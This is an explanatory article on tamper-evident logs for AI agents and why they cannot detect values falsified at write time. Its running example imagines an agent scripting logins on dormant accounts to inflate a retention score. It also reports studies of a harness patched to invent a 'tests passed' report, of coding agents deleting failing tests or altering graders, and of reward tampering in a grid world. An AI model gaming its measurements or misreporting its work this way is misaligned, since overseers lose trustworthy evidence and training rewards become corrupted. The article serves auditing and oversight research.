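# Write-time manipulation: what tamper-evident logs cannot detect

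## What a tamper-evident log guarantees

A tamper-evident log is a record that lets a checker detect whether anyone has changed, deleted or reordered its entries after they were written. Computer scientists worked out the main techniques in the 1990s, with electronic wallets, digital cameras and hacked servers in mind. Developers now apply these techniques to AI agents, programs, usually built on a large language model, that carry out tasks by calling tools such as a database, a browser or a command line.

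Tamper-evident logging techniques detect changes to an entry after the log has stored it, but not whether the entry was true when it was stored. If someone makes a measurement misleading before or while the log records it, the log will preserve the misleading value. This is write-time manipulation, and it matters to anyone deciding whether a logged result is good evidence or safe to train an AI system on.

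### Why operators protect an agent's log

Suppose a company puts an agent in charge of the subscribers to an online service. The outcome the company cares about is whether customers stay. It cannot see next year's renewals yet, so it relies on measurements, such as how often each customer logs in. A sensor turns the event (a person logging in) into a reading (a number in a file). Here, the sensor is a small piece of software that counts logins and passes the count to the log.

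The company's managers can use the logged counts as evidence when deciding whether to keep the agent. The company can also use the counts as the score in reinforcement learning, a training method that strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score. An altered entry then changes what the agent learns to do, in addition to misleading managers.

An intruder might want to alter such a log to remove the traces of a break-in or to frame someone else. *A New Approach to Secure Logging* (Ma and Tsudik, 2008) notes that an experienced attacker often targets the logging system first. The company's own staff may also have something to hide. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that emails customer information to someone who should not have it. The next day, somebody has to establish what happened, whether the rules allowed it and who was responsible, and a log that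 staff could secretly edit is weak evidence for all three. Of the approaches to agent records surveyed in that paper, only two offered any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection.

The case for protection extends to training. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a tamper-evident trail that covers evaluation results, records of human preferences, the reward models built from those preferences, and the training runs that use them.

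### Hashes, keys and anchors

Nearly every tamper-evident log relies on a cryptographic hash function. *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) defines this as a function that compresses a document of any length into a string of fixed length, such that nobody can feasibly find two different documents that produce the same string. The string, called a hash, works as a fingerprint of the document. If someone changes one digit in a logged login count, the hash changes too.

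Hash functions are public. Anyone can compute the hash of anything, including the hash of a forged entry, so a hash alone does not show who produced a record. Two other tools do that:

- A message authentication code (MAC) is a short tag that a program computes from a message and a secret key. Someone who holds the key can recompute the tag and compare. Someone without the key cannot produce a valid tag for a new message. Since checking and making a tag take the same key, a person who can check can also forge.
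- A digital signature splits the key in two. The signer keeps a private key for signing and publishes another key for checking, so a stranger can verify a signature without gaining the power to make one.

*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) describes a way to link records to stop a time-stamping company from back-dating a document for a friendly customer. Each certificate contains a hash of linking information from the one before it, forming a hash chain in which a change to one entry breaks every later link. To insert a back-dated document, the company would have to find a second input with the same hash as the original, which is infeasible. According to the paper, the only remaining fraud is for the company to fabricate an entire chain long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger.

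An anchor, which is a copy of the log's latest fingerprint held by an outside party, closes that gap. Bayer and his coauthors suggested combining the hashes of many documents in pairs, then combining the results in pairs until a single hash remained, and printing that hash in a newspaper each day. Libraries would keep the newspaper on microfilm, and nobody could alter all the copies. Each participant would need to save only the document and the hashes along its path up the tree, about ten for a tree of a thousand documents. Some current designs replace the newspaper with a public blockchain.

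### The Schneier and Kelsey scheme

*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) describes the design that later work on secure logging most often starts from. A machine U keeps a log, and an attacker might take U over. U only occasionally contacts a trusted machine T, which is kept somewhere safe. The design aims to prevent an attacker who takes over U from reading entries made before the takeover, or from changing them without T detecting the change.

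U and T begin by sharing a secret key, A_0. To record entry j, U takes the entry's data, D_j, and a label for its type, W_j, and follows four steps.

1. **Encrypt the data, giving E(D_j).** U derives the encryption key by hashing the label together with the current secret A_j. An attacker who arrives later cannot read the entry. T can still give an auditor the keys to some types of entry and withhold others.
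2. **Extend the chain: Y_j = H(Y_{j-1}, E(D_j), W_j).** H is the hash function. Each Y depends on the previous Y, and so on every entry so far. This step prevents anyone from altering, removing or swapping an early entry while leaving the later ones as they were.
3. **Tag the chain: Z_j = MAC_{A_j}(Y_j).** Because H is public, an attacker could edit an entry and then recompute every Y after it. The tag prevents this, since a new Y needs a new Z, and a new Z needs the key A_j.
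4. **Replace the key: A_{j+1} = H(A_j), and destroy A_j.** Nobody can run a hash function backwards. An attacker who breaks in after entry 500 finds the key for entry 501 and cannot work out any earlier one. T, which has A_0, can run the function forwards and obtain them all.

The fourth step provides most of the protection. If the key were fixed, an attacker who took over U would get it and could re-tag the whole history. Schneier and Kelsey mention one small gap in a footnote. An attacker who takes over U before it has replaced the key learns A_j and can manipulate the entry for that key.

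None of the four steps checks whether D_j is accurate, because the scheme treats it as a string of bytes. Schneier and Kelsey leave its format open and ask only that a reader can understand it and tell it from gibberish. If a customer logged in 4 times and the counter passes on 40, U encrypts, chains and tags the 40, and T will later confirm that U wrote 40. The same holds for working agent software. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) made an agent's control program write false entries in 28 runs, and its own hash chain verified on all 28.

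### Attacks on a three-entry log

Suppose the login counter records 4 logins on Monday (entry 0), none on Tuesday (entry 1) and 5 on Wednesday (entry 2). On Wednesday night, an attacker takes over the machine and finds the log file and the next key, A_3. The table compares what three kinds of protection detect: a hash chain without keys, the chain with Schneier and Kelsey's tags, and a hash chain without keys whose last hash, Y_2, an outsider also holds.

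| Change | Plain hash chain | Chain with tags | Plain chain with an anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit entry 1 and nothing else | Y_1 fails | Y_1 fails | Y_1 fails |
| Edit entry 1, recompute Y_1 and Y_2 | Passes | Z_1 fails | Y_2 differs from the anchor |
| Delete entry 1, recompute the chain | Passes | Second tag fails | Last hash differs from the anchor |
| Cut off entry 2 | Passes | Passes while the log is open | Y_2 is missing |
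| Store a false count in entry 1 on Tuesday | Passes | Passes | Passes |

**Editing.** The attacker overwrites entry 1 to make Tuesday's count look better. T recomputes H(Y_0, E(D_1), W_1), and the result does not match the stored Y_1. A more careful attacker also recomputes Y_1 and Y_2 to make the chain consistent again. T then derives A_1 from A_0 and computes the tag for the new Y_1, which does not match Z_1. The attacker cannot compute a matching Z_1 because the machine destroyed A_1 on Tuesday.

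All this depends on T checking Z_1 and not just the last tag in the file. Ma and Tsudik described an attack that works when T checks only the last tag. The attacker forges Tuesday's entry, recomputes the chain, and then lets the machine record Thursday's entry as usual. The attacker holds A_3, so Thursday's tag is valid even though it covers a chain that contains the forgery. In Schneier and Kelsey's procedure for reading a log that is still on the machine, the auditor checks the chain and sends only the last Y and Z to T, so the forged log passes. T detects the forgery only when it receives the full log and checks every tag.

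If the attacker deletes Tuesday's entry, Wednesday's entry follows Monday's. Its stored hash was computed from Y_1, so recomputing it from Y_0 gives a different value. If the attacker replaces the stored hash with the recomputed one, the tag fails, because T checks the second entry's tag with A_1. The attacker can't compute that tag, since they have only A_3 and the keys derived from it.

**Cutting off the end** of the log leaves no incorrect hash or tag. If Wednesday's entry is removed, the remaining two entries still form a valid log. *BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) points out that every prefix of a valid chain is itself a valid chain, so a truncated log looks the same as one that was always shorter.

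Schneier and Kelsey have a partial solution. When U closes a log normally, it writes a final record and destroys the last key. An attacker who has cut off entry 2 would need A_2 to write anything in its place, so the shortened log can neither continue nor close, and T will detect the cut when it requests the finished file. Ma and Tsudik reply that T may wait a long time. Until the log closes, T cannot predict how many entries there should be, because most systems write an entry when something happens rather than at a fixed rate. An anchor can expose the cut sooner. If an outsider has held Y_2 since Wednesday evening, a log that ends at Y_1 must be incomplete.

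Anchors also help against an operator who ran the machine from the start and could have kept a copy of A_0. The tags offer little protection against such an operator, because they protect against someone who arrives after the old keys are gone. Ali and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem in their own system, a tool that screens plans for editing genomes. The same administrator controls both the log and the program that verifies it, and could therefore rewrite the log from any point and recompute the chain. Their remedy is to publish the latest hash to a store that a second party runs.

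### The limits that Schneier and Kelsey stated

Schneier and Kelsey set out limits that apply to any such scheme. Once an attacker controls the untrusted machine, U, they wrote, "U will write to the log whatever the attacker wants it to write." Cryptography gives strong guarantees only for entries made before the takeover. It also cannot stop anyone from deleting entries, but it can reveal the deletion afterwards if U eventually contacts the trusted machine, T. Preventing deletion requires hardware that can write but not erase, such as a write-once disk or a paper printout.

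If U had a fast and reliable link to T, the scheme would be unnecessary, because U could send each entry to T as it wrote it, and an intruder who later broke into U could not alter T's copy. But the entries would still come from U, which could send false ones.

In their conclusion, they say the main limitation is that an attacker can leave the old entries alone and keep writing new ones. They hoped that a real system would log events such as an attempt to breach its tamper-resistant casing, so that an attacker would have to try to delete those entries. But if an attack triggers no such entry, nobody can be certain that the machine was sound before a given time. An attacker might even log a fake attack hours after the real one. The scheme therefore protects entries written before the takeover but doesn't show when the takeover happened. If an agent has been able to influence its own sensors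 since its first day of work, there may be no period whose entries can be trusted.

### Logs for AI agents keep the same limit

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, September 2026) describes a design that is among the most thorough of its kind. For every action an agent takes, the system records the action the model proposed, the policy checks, any human approval, what ran and what changed, along with the sources, the code version and the chain of delegation. Each event contains the hash of the previous one. The system then groups events into batches, called epochs, and combines the hashes of each batch in a tree like the one Bayer and his coauthors described. It hashes the top of the tree, M_t, together with the previous epoch's root to get the new epoch root, R_t = H(M_t ‖ R_{t-1}), where ‖ means joining two values end to end. Only this 32-byte root goes onto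 a public blockchain, as the anchor.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the design by tampering with a synthetic log of 10,000 events at ten positions. A plain hash chain caught edits and deletions at nine of the ten. It missed tampering with the final event because no later event could reveal the change. Adding the trees caught tampering at all ten. They also tested forks, in which an operator keeps two histories, each internally consistent, and shows them to different people. Only the anchored version detected any forks, and it detected all of them.

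Anchoring is cheap, but events since the last anchor have no outside copy of their fingerprint. At one event per second and 100 events per epoch, the window between anchors is 100 seconds, and anchoring 100,000 events costs about $2.30 on a low-cost network built on the Ethereum blockchain. Cutting the window to 10 seconds raises the cost to about $23.

The perfect detection rates apply to changes in stored records. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly accept that the system cannot guarantee the truth of new entries after an attacker has fully compromised the host. They cite this older limit from the journal version of the scheme, Schneier and Kelsey's *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999). They also say they do not attempt completeness. If an action bypasses the recorder, the chain shows no gap, because it links only the events that the recorder received. As future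 work, they suggest running the recording gateway inside hardware that can prove to outsiders which program it is running. That would make the recorder harder to bypass, but it would not establish that a login counter upstream of the gateway was actually counting logins.

*NovaFabric* (2026), another design from the same month, has a similar limit. It guarantees that the evidence agrees with what the system observed crossing its boundary, and that anyone can detect a later modification. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao and colleagues (2026) conclude that no field in a log reveals an event that nobody wrote down. They recommend comparing the log with a second one kept by a party outside the agent's control.

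### What Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, will soon require high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically over their lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the logs must capture events relevant to identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has been substantially modified, helping the provider monitor the system after it goes on sale, and monitoring its operation in use. For remote biometric identification, the logs must include at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

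The European Union's amending regulation of July 2026 changed the dates when the requirement takes effect. It now applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that count as high-risk because of the product legislation in Annex I. The Act generally covers high-risk systems already on the market by then only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

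Article 12 does not mention hash chains, signatures or any other form of tamper evidence, and it does not require anyone to check that a recorded value is true. Zhao and colleagues point out that it also does not specify which records would settle a particular claim about a system. An operator who implemented all of Schneier and Kelsey's scheme would do more than the article's wording requires, but would still have no check on whether D_j is true.

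## Why a log of false measurements still passes verification

Suppose the subscription company's log shows that 900 of its 1,000 customers logged in during March. Perhaps 900 people used the service, and most of them will renew. Or perhaps only 200 did, and the agent ran a script that opened sessions on 700 dormant accounts. In both cases the counter counted the sessions correctly, and the logging program hashed, chained and tagged the same entries.

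Let L_1 and L_2 be the logs from these two worlds, and let V be any procedure that reads a log and returns a verdict. If L_1 = L_2, then V(L_1) = V(L_2). V can be a program that recomputes hashes, a statistical test or a panel of experts, as long as it uses only the log. The same holds for a reward that the company computes from the log, so the agent gets the same reward for faking 700 logins as it would for winning back 700 customers.

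### What a passing check does to suspicion

Suppose the managers put the chance that the agent manipulated the March count at 10%. They run the verifier, and the log passes. Bayes' rule gives the new probability, where M stands for manipulation:

P(M | pass) = 0.1 × P(pass | M) / [0.1 × P(pass | M) + 0.9 × P(pass | not M)]

An intact chain passes verification whether or not the agent cheated, so both conditional probabilities are 1 and the answer is still 0.1. Random faults don't change this. If a disk error spoils one log in a hundred in either case, both probabilities are 0.99 and cancel.

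The chain check doesn't reveal the manipulation even when the two logs differ. If the script logged in to all 700 accounts at 3 a.m. in alphabetical order, every hash would still match, but a person who read the entries would become suspicious. Such a review can therefore help the managers detect manipulation that the check misses, but only if the manipulation left a visible pattern, and an agent that wants to go unnoticed has every reason to avoid leaving one.

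### Supported, contradicted and undecidable

Zhao and colleagues prove a version of the two-worlds argument for claims that every action an agent took met a stated policy. An auditor can return three verdicts on such a claim:

- **Contradicted:** the required records establish that an authenticated action broke the policy. If the violation consists of something missing, such as a permission that nobody granted, the record that should hold it must be complete for the period.
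- **Supported:** there is evidence that the records captured every relevant action, and each action conformed.
- **Undecidable:** anything else. The auditor then names the missing record.

The term "undecidable" comes from earlier work by Nian and colleagues, who applied it to single actions. They showed that if a log's format omits a field that a policy depends on, nobody can decide from the log whether the policy was followed, however many events the log holds.

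The proof assumes that the audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own records and may sign them. The audited party may leave out an action, but it never records one it did not take. The proof also assumes that independent writers, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately record what passes through them, and that the audited party cannot alter their records. A "world" is one full history of the period, records included, that fits these assumptions. A rule for reaching verdicts is "sound" if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false.

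By the "same records" lemma, a sound rule must return "undecidable" if it reads the same records in two worlds and the claim is true in only one of them. Because the records are the same, the rule must return the same verdict in both worlds. That verdict can't be "supported", because the claim is false in one world, or "contradicted", because it is true in the other.

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the lemma with an invented firm whose agent emails documents. The firm's policy requires a person to approve the recipient and the attachment before each external email. The agent's signed, hash-chained log passes verification and lists three external emails for the month, but the mail gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The verdict on that email is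 "undecidable" until another record shows who sent it.

Contradicting a claim is easier than supporting it. If the approval log is complete, one email without an approval contradicts the claim that every email that month was approved, while supporting the claim requires evidence about every email. Zhao and colleagues deduce that signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints of the agent's own entries can never justify a verdict of "supported" if a violating action could occur without changing the independent records.

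### From missing actions to false values

This model does not cover the login script, because it assumes that the audited party invents nothing. Some of the results hold without that assumption.

The lemma applies whether the agent omits records or invents them, because its proof uses only the fact that the records match while the truth differs. If the claim is that customers are staying, and the log contains the entry "900 logins" whether or not they are, a sound rule has to return "undecidable".

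The result about signatures also holds for measurements, but with a different premise. Zhao and colleagues prove it by adding a violating action that the agent leaves out of its log. For measurements, we can instead replace a case in which the outcome occurred with one in which it did not, but the agent produced the same reading. Every signature still verifies. This argument works only if the agent could have produced that reading. If the agent cannot influence the sensor or the events it counts, the second case may be impossible, and the argument gives no reason to doubt the reading. Someone has to check separately for each sensor whether the agent has that influence.

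When an agent can invent log entries, one exception in the log is not always enough to contradict a claim. In the email case, the gateway showed a delivery from a shared account, and only the agent's own log entry tied that delivery to the agent. That entry does not prove the agent sent the email if the agent could have invented it. A bad reading does not prove a bad outcome either, because an agent judged on improvement might understate January's logins to make February look better. Contradicting a claim therefore requires records that the agent could not influence.

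Having an accurate, independent system write the log may help less with outcomes than with actions. If another team ran the login server, its records would expose a counter that reported 200 sessions as 900. They would not expose a script that opened the extra 700 sessions, because those sessions took place and the server would record them accurately. A customer's intention to renew, unlike an email, does not pass through a gateway that could record it.

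### Numbers that a checker can recompute

For one class of measurements, a checker can detect a false value from the log alone. *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026) describes a format for hardware benchmarks in which the checker tests a reported number against an algebraic identity and rejects a false number with probability 1 − 2^(−k).

A check on matrix multiplication shows how such a bound can arise. Suppose a machine returns C as the product of matrices A and B. The checker picks a random vector x of zeros and ones and compares A(Bx) with Cx, which takes far less work than multiplying the matrices. If C is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time. After k independent vectors, the chance of missing the error is at most 2^(−k), or about one in a million for k = 20.

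This fits the two-worlds argument because the record contains A and B as well as C, so a wrong product makes the record visibly inconsistent. The method works for numbers that can be calculated from other data in the log, unlike a temperature or the number of people who logged in.

### Hearsay's test of a lying harness

Dai and colleagues patched aider, a coding assistant, to write false log entries while it ran. Aider is a harness, the program that passes messages between an agent's model and its tools and also keeps the log. In 14 of the 28 runs, the patch left the model's first reply out of the log. In the other 14, it added a paragraph that the model never produced, reporting that the whole test suite had passed. Aider's hash chain passed verification every time, including in two repetitions on an isolated network.

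The test is more a demonstration in working software than an estimate of a rate. The researchers also planned the lies themselves, so the test does not measure how often agents or harnesses mislead anyone on their own.

Records can also mislead without anyone intending it. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sent several in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply, asked for a single call, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. The unmodified harness dropped rejected replies from its record in 19 of 28 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Dai and colleagues found the gaps only because they kept a separate log outside the harness. Across 365 unaltered records from five harnesses, they judged that 33 would mislead a reader, nearly all of them SWE-agent's, yet a hash chain over any of those records would have verified.

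They also audited sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. None had one. Thirteen kept nothing similar, and the other three kept an append-only log that the framework itself wrote, in one case with a checksum that the framework also computed.

A language model did the auditing and had to quote a file and line for each verdict. A model from another vendor agreed with fifteen of the sixteen verdicts and gave partial credit on the last. Human annotators checked the auditing model only on other properties and agreed with 26 of its 33 judgments, just under the researchers' 80% threshold. The audit covered only frameworks with public source code, which excluded Anthropic's Claude Code. It also examined only what each framework ships with, and a company could add its own outside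 log.

### How often readers notice

The lemma still allows a careful reader to catch a lie that makes the record inconsistent. Dai and colleagues measured how often this happens. They took 115 records of coding runs and made an altered copy of each by removing, changing or inventing one item. Three AI models and a panel of twenty people then judged originals and copies separately, without knowing which was which. Three people from the panel judged each copy, and the majority verdict counted.

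The first two columns of figures in the table are their results. The last two come from applying Bayes' rule to a reader's verdict, starting from a 10% probability that someone had altered the record.

| Reader | Flags an altered copy | Flags a clean original | Suspicion after a flag | Suspicion after no flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% | 51% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% | 18% | 3% |
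| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% | 21% | 7% |
| People, majority of three | 37% | 10% | 30% | 7% |

Reading the records shifts suspicion, but usually not enough to decide whether one was altered. A flag from Claude raises the managers' estimate that a record was altered from 10% to about 50%. Gemini catches most alterations, but it also flags two in five honest records, so its flag is weak evidence.

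The changes that most resemble a false measurement are the rewrites, such as a failing test reported as passing. Claude flagged 39% of these and the human panel 25%. A competent manipulator would probably be caught less often, because the alteration script changed the test's verdict but left the contradictory error trace and exit code in place. A clumsier one would be caught more often, because the researchers had repaired the script over five rounds, until Claude could no longer reliably pick out the altered copy when it saw both versions side by side.

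All 115 alterations were edits to finished records, which an anchored hash chain would have caught. The 28 aider runs test whether readers can spot omissions that the chain cannot detect. Dai and colleagues asked Claude and DeepSeek directly whether each record from those runs was a faithful account, and neither model could tell the records with a missing reply from the honest ones. Claude called 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek flagged 8 of the 14 and 11 of 14 honest ones.

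Claude did much better on the invented paragraph, flagging it in all 14 cases. The paragraph described a test run, but the record contained no output from one. An honest record would have looked different, so the two-worlds argument did not apply. If the patch had also written matching test output, this clue would have disappeared. When the researchers asked only what had happened in the run, however, Claude quoted the invented paragraph as the agent's own report all 14 times.

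Readers also overestimate how well the record supports their conclusions. On the main set of 140 runs, the three models correctly named the software fault in 74% to 91% of the records they answered on. They also had to quote their evidence and mark which quotations rested on something other than the agent's own words. Claude marked 87% of its quotations this way, compared with 69% under a mechanical rule that traced who wrote each passage. Gemini marked 96%, compared with 41% under the rule, and DeepSeek marked 94%, compared with 48%. A manager who asks a model whether a log is well supported is likely to get too favorable an answer.

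### What the chain still contributes

Integrity protection can still reduce the managers' suspicion, because their 10% may cover more than one kind of cheating. Suppose half of it is that someone edited the log afterwards, and half is that the agent manipulated the reading as the log recorded it. If an anchored log passes verification, the managers can rule out editing, and their total suspicion falls from 10% to 5/95, or about 5.3%. All of the remaining suspicion is of write-time manipulation, which is now slightly more likely than before (5.3% against 5%) because editing has been ruled out. The chain is most useful where the operator had both the access and a motive to edit the log.

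How far the managers can rule out editing depends on who holds the outside copy of the latest hash. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a design for controlling agent runs, ranks a hash displayed in the operator's own terminal as weak evidence, one in an append-only build log as better, and one countersigned by a service that the run cannot reach as the strongest of the three. The outside copy matters most for the last entry, which in an agent's run often holds the final verdict on whether the task succeeded, and a reward may depend on that verdict.

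Nian and colleagues grade a log's integrity on four levels: no protection, append-only, hash-chained and signed. The login log could receive the highest grade even though it contains 700 fake sessions.

A chain also keeps anyone from secretly changing a false value to match later evidence. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), accept that a malicious client could insert garbage into their log. They aim to ensure that nobody can later hide or change an event undetected, even if the client who inserted it conspires with whoever runs the log. Suppose a billing system that the agent cannot touch shows that only 150 of the company's customers renewed in June. With a tamper-evident log, the managers can compare the 150 renewals with the 900 logins and ask who had access to the login accounts. The mismatch does not prove manipulation, since customers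 might have left for some other reason, but it gives an investigator somewhere to start. With an editable log, the agent could have lowered the March figure to 180 in the meantime, removing the mismatch.

Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, want to hold researchers to their numbers in this way. An observing program that the author does not control would record each experiment, and an independent service would sign the record. If R is the observer's record, and an author submits a record R* with signature σ*, they require that

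Pr[Verify(R*, σ*) = 1 and R* ≠ R] ≤ ε_sig + ε_hash

where the terms on the right are the tiny probabilities of forging a signature and of finding two inputs with the same hash. They describe this as a guarantee that no false record can pass unless someone breaks the cryptography. But "false" here means different from what the observer recorded. If a script prints an accuracy of 94.7% without training anything, the observer records 94.7%, R* equals R, and the guarantee holds for a made-up number.

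Keita and Homan list this attack and respond by comparing the claimed work with the hardware activity, which exposes crude fakes. A script that uses enough computing time to look real would get through, though they point out that its author would have done most of the work of real research. Their system handles selective reporting better, where an author runs an experiment many times and publishes the best result. It registers every run when it ends, including failures, so the signed record shows how many there were. An author can still hide runs by doing them where the observer is not present.

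The same division appears in technical standards. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's protocols, published *SCITT Architecture* (2026), an architecture for publicly logging signed statements about products in a supply chain. Its stated goal is better auditability and accountability. The working group's charter, reproduced in the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt) Internet Drafts*, excludes methods to stop authenticated issuers from making false claims. A supplier can still lie in such a log, but it will have trouble denying later that it made the statement.

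Holding someone to a false value is useful only if contrary evidence eventually turns up and somebody compares the two. Crosby and Wallach stress that a log nobody examines is not tamper-evident, and they designed theirs to be efficient to examine. Proving that one event is in a log of 80 million takes about 3 kilobytes of data, compared with 800 megabytes for a plain hash chain. If the managers wait for June's renewals before deciding whether to keep the agent, they can compare them with the fixed March figure and count any mismatch against the agent. But if the company used that figure as a training reward in April, the agent has already learned from it. The log can then help the company find which training runs used the bad number, but it cannot undo what the model learned from them.

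## Locating the points where an agent can change a measurement

Anyone who doubts a reading in an intact log has to examine the steps before the log stored it. A diagram of those steps in order, with a list of who can reach each one, shows which parts of the measurement need protection other than the log.

Suppose the subscription company now has 1,000 accounts and counts an account as retained if anyone logged in to it during the past 30 days. At the end of the month, 700 customers intend to stay, and all of them have logged in. The other 300 have lost interest, and their accounts are dormant. The agent runs a script that logs in to 120 of the dormant accounts. The log then shows 820 retained accounts and passes verification.

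### Drawing the path

It is easiest to start from the stored number and work backwards, asking at each step what produced it, until the path reaches the outcome. Read forwards, the company's path looks like this:

customer decides to stay → someone logs in → requests reach the login server → counter records the sessions → clock, account list and 30-day rule → script totals the retained accounts → logging program writes an entry → log stores it

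In general terms, these steps are the outcome, the event, the sensor's surroundings, the sensor, the inputs, the calculation, the logger and the store. The inputs enter the path separately from the sensor's reading. Here, the total depends on the clock and the 30-day rule, which do not come from the counter and are easy to leave out of a first drawing.

The company then works out who can change each step. A list of permissions is a good start, but it may understate what an agent can change. An agent without permission to edit the report script might still be able to edit a library that the script loads, or persuade an engineer to make the change.

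A reviewer also needs to know what traces a change would leave. Scripted logins, for example, might all come from one network address or last two seconds each. Such a trace is useful only if the agent can't remove it and somebody looks for it.

Finally, the company checks whether cryptography covers the step, meaning that a hash, signature or recomputation would expose a change there. The table applies all three questions to the login count.

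| Step | Who can change it | What a change might leave behind | Does cryptography cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome: the customer stays | The customer, and the agent by persuasion, which is its job | Later renewals and payments | No |
| Event: someone logs in | The customer, and anyone with the password or administrator rights | Very short sessions, odd hours, a shared network address | Only if logging in takes a key that the agent cannot use |
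| Surroundings: requests reach the server | Anyone who can send, copy or block traffic | Differences from the network provider's records | No |
| Sensor: the counter | Developers, and any agent that can install code | A new program version | In part: a signature can show which program ran, but not that it counts correctly |
| Inputs: clock, account list, 30-day rule | Analysts, and any agent that can edit settings | An entry in the settings history | Only against changes made after someone recorded a hash of them |
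| Calculation: the total | Whoever maintains the script | A different total when someone reruns it | Yes, if the log holds the data behind the total |
| Logger: the program that writes the entry | Whoever runs the agent's software | Differences from a log kept elsewhere | No |
| Store: the log file | Administrators and intruders | A broken hash or tag, or a mismatch with the anchor | Yes |

A row needs attention if the agent can reach the step, a change there would leave little evidence, and cryptography does not cover the step. For the login count, the event is the most exposed step if the agent has administrator rights, as an agent that handles customer support might.

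Changing an input takes little effort, and every later step then works correctly on the wrong input. If the agent replaces the 30-day rule with a 60-day rule, a customer who last logged in six weeks ago counts as retained. Setting the clock back two weeks has the same effect. If the company checks a sample of 100 accounts instead of all 1,000, an agent that controls the sample can pick the 100 busiest. Software tests have the same weakness. A coding agent that fails one of 50 tests can raise its score from 98% to 100% by deleting that test. Coding agents have already altered the timers and graders used to score them.

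The company can protect inputs against later edits by recording a hash of the rule, the account list and any test files before the agent starts work. The hash can't show that the 30-day rule was sensible, or that the agent had no part in writing it.

Signing the sensor's output also gives limited protection. On his blog page *Entries Tagged "integrity"*, Schneier treats the integrity of inputs, processing and storage as separate problems, and warns that "encrypting corrupted data just locks in errors." For inputs, he recommends authenticating the source of the data, signing sensor readings and comparing several different channels. Of these three measures, only comparing channels could expose the script, because the login server would sign a count that included the 120 scripted logins.

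### False records and misleading events

The agent could have produced the figure of 820 by changing almost any step. If it edits the report script to add 120 to every total, the entry "820 accounts had a login this month" is false, because only 700 did. Anyone who compares the total with the server's list of sessions will find the difference.

In the constructed case, the 120 sessions took place, so the same entry is true. The mistake comes later, when a manager takes "820 accounts had a login" to mean "820 customers are staying."

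The company needs a second record of the same event, such as the server's own session list, to detect a false record. If the record is true but the event it describes is misleading, the company needs evidence about the outcome, such as an inspection of some of the accounts.

If a company logs "820 customers retained" and the entry is false, a reader can't tell whether the counting or the definition is at fault. It is better to log the sessions the sensor can detect, with their times and accounts, and to record the rule that turns sessions into "retained customers" in a separate entry. A later investigator can then apply a stricter rule to the same sessions.

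Whether a physical sensor's record counts as true can depend on which part of the world it describes. If someone holds a lit match under a thermometer, the reading may be accurate for the air touching the probe but wrong for the room.

### Agents are meant to influence events

The table lists the event as a step that the agent can change, but the company employs the agent to change events. Suppose the agent notices that a lapsed customer never found a feature they had asked for, and sends them a short guide. The customer logs in and starts using the service again. The agent caused that login, and the company should want it to.

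The agent must be able to influence logins to do its job, so the company cannot treat influence at this step as a sign of tampering. It has to check whether the reading rose because the outcome improved or for some other reason.

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) developed a way to draw those routes. Their causal influence diagrams use squares for an agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it tries to maximize and circles for everything else. A solid arrow from X to Y means that X can affect Y. The agent can have a reason to influence X for the sake of reward only if X lies on a path of arrows from one of its decisions to a reward.

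Let A_1 be the agent's action, S_2 the state of the world afterwards, O_2 the observation of that state and R_2 the reward. Two further quantities describe the measuring system. Θ^O_2 is the relationship between the state and the observation, so that O_2 = O(S_2; Θ^O_2). Θ^R_2 is the reward function in use, meaning the program that converts observations into a score. Combining the diagrams in the paper gives three kinds of route from action to reward:

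- **Doing the task:** A_1 → S_2 → O_2 → R_2. The agent wins back a customer, the customer logs in and the score rises.
- **Tampering with the reward function:** A_1 → Θ^R_2 → R_2. The agent changes the 30-day rule or the script that computes the score.
- **Tampering with the reward function's inputs:** A_1 → Θ^O_2 → O_2 → R_2. The agent leaves the script alone and gives it misleading observations.

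Everitt and colleagues illustrate both kinds of tampering in a small grid world where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds, and the designers want diamonds in a goal area. In one version, the reward function starts out wrong and rewards rocks. A user will correct it if the agent walks past, but the agent can also step on tiles that switch the reward for each object between −1 and +1. The agent earns the most by setting both rewards to +1 and collecting both rocks and diamonds. In another version, the agent can add fake diamonds to what the reward function observes, like pictures taped to a camera lens. The agent earns the most by covering its whole view with fake diamonds and walking to the goal area.

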